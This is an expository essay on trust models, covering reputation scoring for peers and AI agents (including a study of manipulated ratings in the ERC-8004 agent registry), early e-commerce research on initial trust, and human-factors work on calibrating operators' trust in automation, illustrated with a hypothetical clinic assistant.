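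Some of this variety was unavoidable, because applications differ in the evidence they have. An auction site records what a buyer paid and whether she complained, while a file-sharing network has only scattered reports from peers, some of whom are lying. Applications also face different attacks. Attackers who create new identities are a serious threat to a network that anyone can join anonymously, but a much smaller one to a hospital that checks its staff's documents.

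Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A decoy file wastes a few minutes, while the fake painting would have cost its buyer a fortune. Jøsang gives the example of an old, worn rope. Someone who thinks it might snap would refuse to climb down it from the third floor in a fire drill, but she might use it in a real fire, even though she thinks it is no safer. In Jøsang's terms, her *reliability trust* is the same in both cases, but her *decision trust* changes because her alternatives do. The beta score and EigenTrust estimate something like reliability and leave the decision to the user, whereas Marsh tried to calculate both.

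The economist Williamson objected that "trust" adds nothing to such calculations, since probability, utility and risk already cover them. He would have reserved the word for close personal relationships, where people don't track what they give and get. Jøsang replied that economic theory doesn't explain how to collect ratings, protect them from manipulation and deliver them to the people who need them. That justifies the engineering, but not calling the resulting number "trust". Gollmann's complaint about the word in security applies here too.

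Other differences between trust models were harder to justify. Jøsang observed that academic proposals lacked coherence, and that researchers usually designed systems from scratch and rarely built on each other's work. The thesis *A framework for decentralised trust reasoning* likewise found that existing models were designed ad hoc. In *And so, to Calculations*, a trust researcher complains that models have grown so complex, partly to handle attacks and varied circumstances, that only people with a doctorate in mathematics can follow them. Such complexity would be a particular drawback at the clinic, where a patient might reasonably ask why the assistant chose one pharmacy over another.

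### AI agents that deal with strangers

Marsh's scenario now occurs in commerce. AI agents built on language models can plan a task, use other software and pay for services. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each. Kroehl's company runs a trust service for agents, so he has a stake in the problem.

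Suppose the clinic's assistant wants to order a repeat prescription from a pharmacy's agent that it has never dealt with. Hu and Rong compared the ways in which one agent can come to trust another, and Kroehl lists their six categories: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. At the clinic they might look like this:

| Kind of trust | What the assistant could rely on | What could still go wrong |
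|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential it can verify, such as a regulator's signed statement that the pharmacy has a licence | A licensed pharmacy may run a faulty agent |
| Claim | The agent's own description of its skills | The operator can write anything |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran | The right program may give a wrong answer |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator loses if the agent cheats | The deposit may be smaller than the harm |
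| Reputation | Ratings from earlier clients | The clients may be fake |
| Constraint | Limits on the agent, such as a cap on what it can charge | An agent can do harm within its limits |

Hu and Rong concluded that no single kind is enough. They favoured proof and stake for actions with serious consequences, partly because language models can be deceived or manipulated.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) relies largely on operators' claims about their agents. Each agent has an *agent card*, a file in which its operator describes what the agent can do and how to contact it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the protocol specifies how agents communicate but leaves each application to decide whether to trust the agent at the other end.

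ERC-8004 is an attempt to fill that gap. It is a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers whose past entries are very hard to alter, and it launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which lists its services and may include its Agent2Agent address. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else.
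- The reputation registry records ratings. Each consists of a number, up to two tags saying what the number measures, and the address of the account that gave it. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by running the task again.

A program that requests an agent's score from the reputation registry chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the registry returns the average, so no agent has an official score. Anyone except an agent's owner can rate the agent, and they don't have to show that they have used it.

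### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, the fees and the payments they could trace. They found no validation registry operating on the main networks. The identity and reputation registries had grown quickly, to about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

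| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
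| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, and bulk transactions had created nearly half of the agents. Even the agents in the table's second row had only declared a service, which doesn't prove that the service worked. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports a similar finding by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that early use of ERC-8004 involved many registrations but little actual operation.

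Xiong and colleagues then set four conditions an average rating must meet before anyone can use it as a sign of trustworthiness, and the registry met none of them.

The ratings have to measure the same thing on the same scale. Some reviewers used 0 to 5, others 0 to 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this, because reviewers used different scales under the same tag. On Ethereum, the ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher.

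A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the average at will. To shift an average from *m* to a target τ when there are already *n* ratings, an attacker needs to submit just one more rating, with this value:

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

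Each rating should reflect a real interaction, but almost none came with a proof of payment or a link to a task. Reviewers may have had real interactions without attaching evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents commonly use there. Only 6.2% had. Some of the rest may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it is very unlikely that all of them were paying customers.

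Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than it can earn. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. An attack is therefore cheap, but these figures don't measure its profit, because an attacker who changes a score doesn't collect the agent's past income. The sums at stake were also still tiny.

The figures on coordinated reviewers need the most caution. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source, which would happen if one person had set up many fake accounts (a *Sybil attack*). But a currency exchange or a platform can also fund many unrelated people. The case for coordination is stronger because accounts in the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same tags. Among agents that also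 had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the plain average as a trust score. The standard warns that fake reviewers can distort unfiltered averages, and it leaves scoring to other services, which are supposed to develop later. So the study shows that the registry isn't yet usable on its own, but it doesn't rule out a good scoring service built on top of it.

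Such a service could borrow from the older models. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting would ignore reviewers with no reputation, and EigenTrust would lower the scores of groups whose members only praise each other. Xiong and colleagues recommend similar protections, including fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence and proof of a real interaction. However, EigenTrust needs pre-trusted peers and discounting needs some reviewers with an established reputation, so somebody would have to choose them, even though the system is designed to work without anyone in charge.

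### What a high score tells a patient

Suppose the clinic's website shows an average rating of 95 for its assistant. The ratings may describe how often the assistant was online, since common tags on Ethereum include whether an agent is running, whether other programs can reach it and how fast it responds. A patient might take the 95 to mean that the assistant gives good medical advice, but an assistant can rate highly on all of these tags and still get a dose wrong.

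The assistant may also have changed since it earned the score. Its owner could replace the language model or transfer the identity to another company, and the old ratings would stay with that identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity bind together its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and the evidence of its past behaviour. A patient could then at least find out whether the ratings belong to the assistant she is using.

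With better data, a score could be useful. If clinics rated a pharmacy's agent only after a completed order, and only on whether the right medicine arrived, a high average over several hundred orders would give the next clinic good evidence of the agent's ability at that task, which is one part of actual trustworthiness. It would give little evidence about the agent's benevolence, for example whether it steers clinics towards the pharmacy's most profitable brands.

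Even an accurate score doesn't measure the patient's own trust, and she may be unwilling to follow the assistant's advice even if other programs have rated the assistant highly. A greater danger is that a displayed score might raise patients' trust, as certification did in the survey by Bracic and colleagues, even if fake reviewers had produced the score.

Often the patient will never see the score, because her agent uses it on her behalf. Kroehl gives an example of a file that limits the value of each transaction a shopping agent may make and forbids it to deal with anyone whose trust score is below 60. This is a cooperation threshold like Marsh's, except that Marsh's rises with the perceived risk and this one is fixed. The spending limit partly compensates for that, but price is a poor guide to medical risk. A skin cream and a heart medicine may cost the same, so a clinic that used such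 a file would have to set a stricter threshold for the heart medicine.

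## Online shops from 1998: the study of trust at first encounter

A newly opened online shop has no history from which to calculate a reputation score. In the late 1990s, most visitors to such a shop knew nothing about its owner. Researchers in information systems, a field between computing and management, wanted to know what would make these visitors trust the shop enough to buy from it. They called this *initial trust*, meaning trust in a party before the trustor has any first-hand experience with it.

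Shoppers' reasons to hesitate included uncertainty about how a seller would behave and the risk that hackers would steal their personal information (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2002, *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*). *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, 2004) cites a survey in which 49% of online buyers had used the web for more than two years before their first purchase. A new visitor who was put off by a shop would probably not return.

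Initial trust was also convenient to study. A researcher could show people an unfamiliar website, ask whether they would buy from it or act on its advice, and collect the answers in one sitting. Following real customers for a year would have taken far more time and a shop willing to help. McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, add that a survey needs to define only one type of trust. Each researcher therefore defined the type that suited their study, which is one reason the definitions multiplied.

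### How strangers can trust each other at once

Many theorists had assumed that trust grows slowly from a low starting point. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) reports that researchers who used games to study cooperation at first presumed that trust began at zero. But in 1994 Kramer found high trust among MBA students who had never met. In 1995 Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe gave people money that they could pass to a stranger, who might or might not send some back. Many participants passed money on, though they had little reason to expect a return.

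McKnight, Cummings and Chervany tried to explain such results in 1998. In their model, someone who knows nothing about a particular trustee relies on her general attitude to people, her confidence in the rules and institutions around them both, and whatever category she can put the trustee in. A patient who meets a new doctor may trust him because he is a doctor, because a friend recommended him, or because the hospital would dismiss him for malpractice. The model also includes an illusion of control, in which the trustor's own small actions lead her to overestimate how much she can influence the outcome.

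The game results are weaker evidence for this than the survey, because people may pass money to a stranger out of generosity. Lewicki and colleagues warn that decision errors and boredom can also change how much players cooperate. But the model doesn't depend on the games. McKnight and Chervany asked an employee whether she trusted a newly hired manager she had never met. She said she did, because she always trusted new people until they gave her a reason not to.

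### The four parts of the 2002 model

McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar turned these ideas into a questionnaire for websites. Their model has four parts, and each can influence the ones after it.

*Disposition to trust* is a general willingness to depend on others, much like the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. McKnight and Chervany divide it into faith in humanity, which is the assumption that people are usually well-meaning and dependable, and a trusting stance, which is a policy of treating them as if they were. The employee with the new manager had a trusting stance, but she may have had little faith in humanity and adopted the stance because she had found no benefit in suspicion.

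*Institution-based trust* concerns the setting. A shopper has *structural assurance* if she believes that laws, guarantees and technology such as encryption make the web safe. She perceives *situational normality* if things look as they should. To show how people can react when things don't, McKnight and Chervany retell an experiment by the sociologist Garfinkel, in which a man mentioned that he'd had a flat tyre and became hostile when the experimenter asked what he meant. A shop that asked for a passport number before showing its prices might cause similar alarm.

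*Trusting beliefs* are beliefs about a particular seller, mainly its competence, benevolence and integrity. They correspond closely to the three grounds for trust in the model by Mayer and colleagues.

A shopper's *trusting intentions* include her willingness to depend on the seller and her estimate of how likely she is to do so. In *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships* (2001), McKnight and Chervany propose that a seller's actions affect what customers do partly by changing their beliefs about the seller and their trusting intentions. For example, a money-back guarantee might improve a shopper's opinion of the seller and so make her more willing to order.

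Mayer and colleagues had used "trust" only for the willingness to depend on someone, and treated beliefs about that person as its causes. McKnight's group used "trust" for both. Under their definition, a new design that "increased trust" could have made visitors think better of the shop without making them more willing to depend on it.

### A test on 343 students

In the 2004 study, McKnight and colleagues used the questionnaire with 343 students at three large US universities. The scenario was the same as in 2002. The air conditioner in the student's flat is broken, the landlord has ignored repeated calls, and legal action may be necessary. A friend mentions an advertisement for LegalAdvice.com, a site the researchers had built for the experiment.

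The study compared two stages of initial trust. In the *introductory stage*, a consumer has only heard about a site. In the *exploratory stage*, she visits it but has not yet done business with it. So the students answered questions about trust twice, once after reading the description and again after using the site to find out their rights.

McKnight and colleagues also varied the description at random. Some students read that one of the nation's 50 top-rated law firms ran the site. Some read that the site carried a seal from either TRUSTe, which certified privacy policies, or the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, and then saw that seal on every page.

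To measure trusting beliefs, the study had students rate statements such as "LegalAdvice.com would probably be honest in how it deals with me." To measure trusting intentions, it asked whether they would rely on the site's information and feel confident acting on it. The table gives the results for trusting beliefs. A coefficient of 0.25 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on that factor scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on trusting beliefs, other things being equal.

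| Factor | Before the visit | After the visit | After the visit, with site quality added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Structural assurance | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Statement about the law firm | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Privacy seal | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Trial lawyers' seal | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Perceived site quality | | | 0.68 |
| Variation explained | 13% | 12% | 56% |

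All the coefficients were statistically significant except those for the seals. The pattern for trusting intentions was similar but weaker. Site quality had a coefficient of 0.40, and the full set of factors explained 25% of the variation.

The seals failed to raise trust, even though 83% of the students who were shown one remembered it. Many students didn't know what the TRUSTe seal meant, and many others suspected that the site was only trying to look careful with their data. The trial lawyers' association may have been a poor choice of endorser, since students rated their confidence in attorneys at 4.4 out of 7, lower than the 4.8 for their trusting beliefs about the website. With little more than a hundred students per seal, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is still evidence against the common practice of adding a badge and expecting users to trust the site.

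One sentence about the law firm did more than either seal, although students may have taken "top 50" to refer to the firm's size.

McKnight and colleagues concluded that a good site builds trust better than seals or advertising once people have seen it. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because they assigned the seals and the statement at random but showed everyone the same website. "Site quality" is therefore only each student's rating of that site, and a student in a generous mood would rate both quality and trust highly. This seems to have happened, since site ratings correlated at 0.41 with the trusting beliefs that students reported *before* they saw the site, which its design can't have caused. The figure of 0.68 therefore probably overstates how much trust a shop would gain by improving its pages.

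McKnight and colleagues had also predicted that disposition, structural assurance and advertising would matter less after the visit than before it. None of the three effects dropped significantly, and only the coefficient for disposition fell at all. The researchers called this result tentative because the whole session lasted about 35 minutes. They also acknowledged that no participant bought anything or acted on the advice during the session.

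### Returning customers

In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) studied why experienced online shoppers return to a shop. They report that online sellers pay considerably more than traditional shops to attract a new customer, which gives online sellers a financial reason to care whether customers come back.

They argued that a shopper deals with both a seller and a piece of software. They therefore combined trust with the *technology acceptance model* (the TAM of the title), which explains people's use of a technology by how useful and easy to use they think it is. A shopper might leave an online bookshop either because its search page is hard to use or because she no longer trusts the owner.

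Trust can also fall without a failed delivery. Gefen and colleagues give the example of Amazon sharing its database of customer activity, which was legal but unwelcome to customers. A questionnaire given before the first purchase couldn't have recorded customers' reaction. The researchers concluded that sellers need to keep rebuilding trust.

Gefen and colleagues found that structural assurance affected trust in the seller among these experienced shoppers too. Most theories, including the two-stage model of 2004, predict that such general beliefs matter less as people get to know a particular seller. That may well be true, but this finding suggests that they still matter somewhat.

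### From the seller to the software

Most of this research studied trust in companies. In 2011 McKnight, Carter, Thatcher and Clay published *Trust in a Specific Technology*, which studied trust in the software itself. A spreadsheet has no goodwill towards its user, so they replaced beliefs about people with beliefs about functions. Competence became *functionality*, whether the software can do what the task needs. Benevolence became *helpfulness*, whether its help features give useful assistance. Integrity became *reliability*, whether it works consistently.

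Neither list fits an AI assistant well. Suppose a patient suspects that her clinic's assistant recommends scans because the clinic sells them. She could still agree that it has the right functions, offers help and works every time, so measuring the 2011 beliefs would not reveal her suspicion. The older questions about benevolence would, but she might answer them about the clinic, the company that built the assistant or the assistant itself. A researcher using either list would have to specify which of these the questions are about.

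Research on trust in people and organisations still outnumbers research on trust in technology. Lacity, Schuetz and colleagues (2023), in *IT's a Matter of Trust*, reviewed 214 articles from eight leading information-systems journals. They counted 218 assessments of trust in people or organisations, 75 of trust in technology and 12 of trust in institutional safeguards. (Some articles assessed more than one.)

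### Snapshots

Lewicki and colleagues complained in 2006 that most research on trust measured it only once, as a static "snapshot". They were reviewing studies of trust between people, but the criticism applies equally to surveys of online shops. Suppose two customers both rate their trust in a shop at 5 out of 7, but last month one rated it 3 and the other 7. A single survey would not show that the first is warming to the shop and the second is about to leave.

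A single scale can also give the same score to people with different attitudes. Lewicki and colleagues describe a school of thought that treats trust and distrust as separate, each starting low and growing as reasons accumulate. A new customer then has few reasons for either, while an old customer may have many reasons for both, such as excellent products and a very unfair returns policy. Both customers might choose the middle of a scale that runs from distrust to trust.

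Information-systems researchers knew about these problems. McKnight and colleagues listed the short session among the limits of their 2004 study and called for tests at later stages, such as the first purchase. In 2013, Söllner and Leimeister published a critique of the field's research on the antecedents, or causes, of trust. Lacity and colleagues found that many qualitative articles had examined trust as a process, and praised the field for it. The criticism that researchers concentrated on first encounters therefore applies more to the survey models than to the field as a whole.

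The survey models were very influential, though. McKnight's curriculum vitae (2016) lists 3,185 citations for the 1998 theory and 2,983 for the 2002 questionnaire, but only 194 for the two-stage study. This is partly because other researchers can reuse a questionnaire, whereas they only cite a finding. Still, far more of them took up a tool designed for strangers than the study that tested how trust shifts even within a first visit. McKnight later worked on how trust in technology changes.

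### What carries over to an AI assistant

A patient who opens the clinic's assistant for the first time is in much the same position as the students. LegalAdvice.com is a closer parallel to a health chatbot than a bookshop would be, because it gave advice rather than selling goods, and that advice could be wrong and harm anyone who acted on it.

**Seals** can carry over if patients know and respect whoever issues them. The TRUSTe seal had no effect, but in the survey by Bracic and colleagues, certification raised trust. These results are compatible because the survey explained the endorsement in words, while many of the students did not know what the TRUSTe logo meant. A clinic would probably do better to write "The regulator tested this assistant on questions about medicines", if that is true, than to display an unexplained badge.

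**Brand and reputation** carry over through *trust transfer*, in which people who trust one party extend that trust to another party connected with it. A patient who has relied on her clinic for twenty years may trust the assistant because it is on the clinic's website. Lacity and colleagues accept that trust passes along such links "to a degree" and call for more research on the limits. One limit here is that her doctors have shown her they can treat patients, but not that they can choose software, and another company may have built the assistant. In Jøsang's terms, she has good grounds for functional trust in the clinic (to treat her) and is using them to justify referral trust (to recommend an assistant).

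**Site quality** also has a counterpart in the clear layout and fluent answers of an AI assistant. Both are risky cues, but the assistant's is riskier because its text is the product, and wrong answers can be as well written as right ones. A shop's customer can admire the website and still see that the kettle is broken. The 2004 study didn't test whether students could tell good legal advice from bad.

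Baltes and colleagues cite Manzini and others, who argue that trust in an AI assistant requires evidence about its design, its developer's behaviour and the outside bodies that oversee it. A respected seal can provide some of the evidence about oversight, and a company's reputation can provide some about the developer. But a patient can't learn from either whether the assistant is good at answering the kind of question she is about to ask.

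That last gap is wider for an assistant than for a shop because an assistant's tasks vary so much. The students answered questions about one site's advice on one kind of problem. A patient may ask the clinic's assistant to explain a leaflet on Monday, then ask it on Thursday whether her chest pain can wait. Her first impression comes from Monday's task, and the assistant's design and branding look the same on Thursday.

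They also look the same after the company replaces the assistant's language model, so a survey of first impressions can go out of date like an old reputation score. An online shop can change owners too, but its customers can at least notice if parcels start arriving late.

The assistant's errors may surface late or not at all, which is the hardest difference to design around. In the two-stage model, a customer becomes fully familiar with a business once she has seen whether it keeps its promises. With a parcel, this takes a few days. But if the assistant tells a patient to wait and she recovers, the advice may have been good or she may never have been very ill. A patient it wrongly reassures may not get a diagnosis for months. Even after fifty consultations, a patient could have little more first-hand evidence about the assistant's medical judgement than she had on the first day.

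## Operators and machines: trust that should match what the system can do

An operator who supervises a machine usually has better evidence about it than a patient has about an assistant's medical judgement. She may run the same controller for years and can often see the result when it goes wrong. Researchers in *human factors*, the field that studies how people work with equipment, became interested in trust because even with this evidence, operators relied on automation too much or too little.

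Researchers call relying on automation too much *misuse* and rejecting what it can do *disuse*, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

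Misuse and disuse are behaviours. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They read the "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' definition as an intention, and place trust one step earlier, between a person's beliefs about the machine and her intention to use it. Workload and other factors also affect that intention.

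### Faults in a simulated milk plant

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant, and could control its two pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust had risen slightly while the pumps worked, and it fell sharply after each fault.

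Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for fighter pilots. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

"Fault" is a code from 1 to 4 for pumps that were off by about 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. "Performance" is how well the operator and the plant did together, as a percentage of the best possible result.

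Suppose performance stays at 80%. Without faults, trust settles at about 9.1. A single fault of the largest size lowers it to 6.2, and it recovers to 8.6 and then 8.8 over the next two trials. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 5.0. In the experiment, though, people's trust began to recover even while a fault continued, because they learned to work around it. The equation can reproduce that recovery only through the performance terms, as operators get better results from a pump that is still faulty.

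The equation also predicts that trust eventually returns to 9.1 after a brief fault, but Lee and See report that it didn't fully recover. They suggest that an operator who has switched a pump to manual can no longer see how well the automatic controller works, so she doesn't find out that it has improved.

Later studies are roughly consistent with this explanation. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that drivers in a simulator regained trust after a malfunction followed by working automation. *Most people don't trust automation*, a researcher's account of another study, describes a much worse case. The system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but users' trust kept falling, even after the system had become perfect. One proposed explanation is that users learned early that their own judgement was better and stopped considering the system's advice. In another experiment,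 where reliability started at 70%, trust did rise.

People's use of the automatic controllers depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. A model that combined operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of automation. Operators tended to take over when they trusted themselves more than the machine. An operator may therefore stop using a controller because she has become better at the job, even if she trusts the controller as much as before.

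### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is *overtrust*, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is *distrust*, which can lead to disuse.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is right on 90% of routine questions and 50% of unusual ones, and that it gets equal numbers of each. A patient accepts 70% of its answers to both kinds, and within each kind she can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. (Accepting an answer is reliance, but assume here that it reflects her trust.) Over 200 questions, she would do this:

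| | 100 routine questions | 100 unusual questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 35 | 98 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Right answers rejected | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3 | 15 | 18 |

She trusts the assistant too little on routine questions and too much on unusual ones. Her trust still looks perfectly calibrated on average, because the assistant is right 70% of the time and she accepts 70% of its answers. She accepts 42 wrong answers and rejects 42 right ones, so the two kinds of error cancel out in the average.

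*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This patient's trust has no resolution, because she accepts answers to both kinds of question equally often, even though the assistant's accuracy differs by 40 percentage points between them. If she accepted 75% of routine answers and 65% of unusual ones, her resolution would be better but still poor.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high *functional specificity*, she would have a separate level of trust for each thing the assistant does. With high *temporal specificity*, her trust would change when the assistant's capability changed, for example after the company replaced the language model.

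People can show functional specificity under the right conditions. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But the plant made this fairly easy, since each pump was a separate object with its own controls. The assistant answers every question in the same window, so a patient would have to work out for herself where one function ends and the next begins.

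### Hoff and Bashir's layers

Two patients may trust the assistant equally for different reasons. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies of trust in automation published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers, the last of which has two parts. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes each layer.

*Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. It resembles the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. Lee and See cite an experiment in which more trusting people were, perhaps unexpectedly, better at detecting automation failures. People who scored high on a scale of "complacency" about automation detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be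 better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, though they say this needs further investigation.

*Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including the risk and the person's workload, mood and self-confidence. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A patient who has managed her diabetes for thirty years might likewise lose trust in the assistant after one bad answer about insulin, but forgive a similar mistake about a rash.

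*Initial learned trust* comes from what she knows before she uses the system, such as its reputation or her experience with similar products. It is close to the initial trust that researchers studied in online shops. Instructions can strongly affect it. When Muir and Moray gave operators of a pasteurisation plant a written description of what the automation was for, the operators began with high faith in it.

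*Dynamic learned trust* develops during use, as the system performs well or badly, but it doesn't depend only on the system's record. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials. A failure by the aid lowered trust more than a success raised it, and it lowered trust further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A success raised trust more if the participant's own first answer had been wrong. So if the assistant wrongly tells two patients not to worry, the one who sees a doctor anyway and is cured may end up trusting it more than the other does.

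How the basis of trust changes over time is less certain. Muir and Moray found that the best predictor of overall trust was at first faith in the machine, then its dependability, and later its predictability. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor from the start and generally remained so. The replication doesn't settle the question, because it was small and its participants had grown up with far more automation than the original ones. But designers should be wary of assuming that trust always develops in the order Muir and Moray found.

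Distinguishing the layers is useful mainly because they need different remedies. If a patient distrusts the assistant because of a news story about another chatbot, the clinic can explain how the two differ, but if the assistant gave her a wrong dose last month, the clinic has to fix the assistant.

### When success means less trust

The online-shop researchers mostly studied how to get customers to trust a seller enough to buy or come back. In human factors, an intervention can succeed by lowering trust. If the clinic added a warning to the assistant's unusual answers, and the patient then accepted 40% of them instead of 70%, a team measured on adoption would record a loss. A human-factors researcher would count the change as a gain if she checked the rejected answers with a nurse.

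Some of the field's remedies would look strange in an adoption study. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. The designers deliberately made the automation less convenient by having it hand the engine task back to participants for ten minutes, which made them substantially better at noticing its later failures.

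The two aims coincide when people trust a good system too little. The paper-mill operators might have benefited from trusting their controllers more, and so would the patient who rejects 27 correct answers to routine questions. But if a company responded with a campaign to raise trust in general, the patient would probably also accept more of the wrong answers to unusual questions.

### What counts as appropriate

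Researchers don't share a single definition of "appropriate trust". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) maps the competing concepts by whether they concern people's beliefs, intentions or actions.

The disagreement affects how one would judge the patient. Kraus and colleagues, drawing on work by Muir from 1987, describe calibrated trust as an exact match with the system's capabilities and performance. Suppose the patient accepts 90% of routine answers and 50% of unusual ones. Her acceptance now matches the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question, but she still accepts 34 wrong answers and rejects 34 right ones. She would do better to accept every routine answer and take every unusual question to a nurse. She would then act on only ten wrong answers, but the nurse would have a hundred questions to handle. Whether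 that is worthwhile depends on the nurse's time and on how much a wrong answer could harm the patient, neither of which can be learned from the assistant's accuracy.

A definition based only on the match also counts trust that reaches the right level by luck. If the patient accepts 90% of routine answers because she likes the clinic's logo, her trust may be at the right level now, but the logo gives her no reason to accept fewer answers if the assistant gets worse.

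Trust and capability are also often measured in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Lee and See illustrate calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. But operators in the 1992 experiment rated their trust from 1 to 10, while the pump's error was a percentage, and nobody can say whether a rating of 6 is too high for a pump that is 35% off. An average from the widely used questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury has the same problem. Researchers can show that trust moves in the right direction when capability changes, but showing that it has reached the right level is much harder. Acceptance rates, as in the example of the patient, have the same units as accuracy, but they measure reliance rather than trust.

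Researchers now apply these ideas to AI agents, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* says that understanding how people calibrate their trust in these agents is a central challenge for human factors. Calibrated trust is harder to define for general-purpose AI, because there is no single reliability figure for trust to match. Even for the simple assistant with two kinds of question, overall accuracy depends on who is asking. It is right 86% of the time for a patient who asks nine-tenths routine questions, and 54% of the time for one who asks nine-tenths unusual questions. The clinic would mislead both patients if it advertised the assistant as "70% accurate".

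The clinic could address this through functional specificity, publishing a figure for each kind of question, but a real assistant handles far more than two kinds, and somebody has to decide how to divide them. The patient must then recognise which kind hers is. She may think she is asking a routine question about a headache tablet, not knowing that her kidney disease makes it unusual.

She also lacks the feedback that shaped trust in the experiments. Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was correct, and the pasteurisation operators could watch the plant's output. Because they could learn of errors quickly, they probably adjusted their trust better than a patient could. A clinic that wanted her trust to follow the assistant's accuracy would have to supply some of that feedback, for instance by having a doctor review a sample of the answers she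 had received and tell her which were wrong.

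## Trustworthy AI from 2019: a property of the system or an attitude of the user

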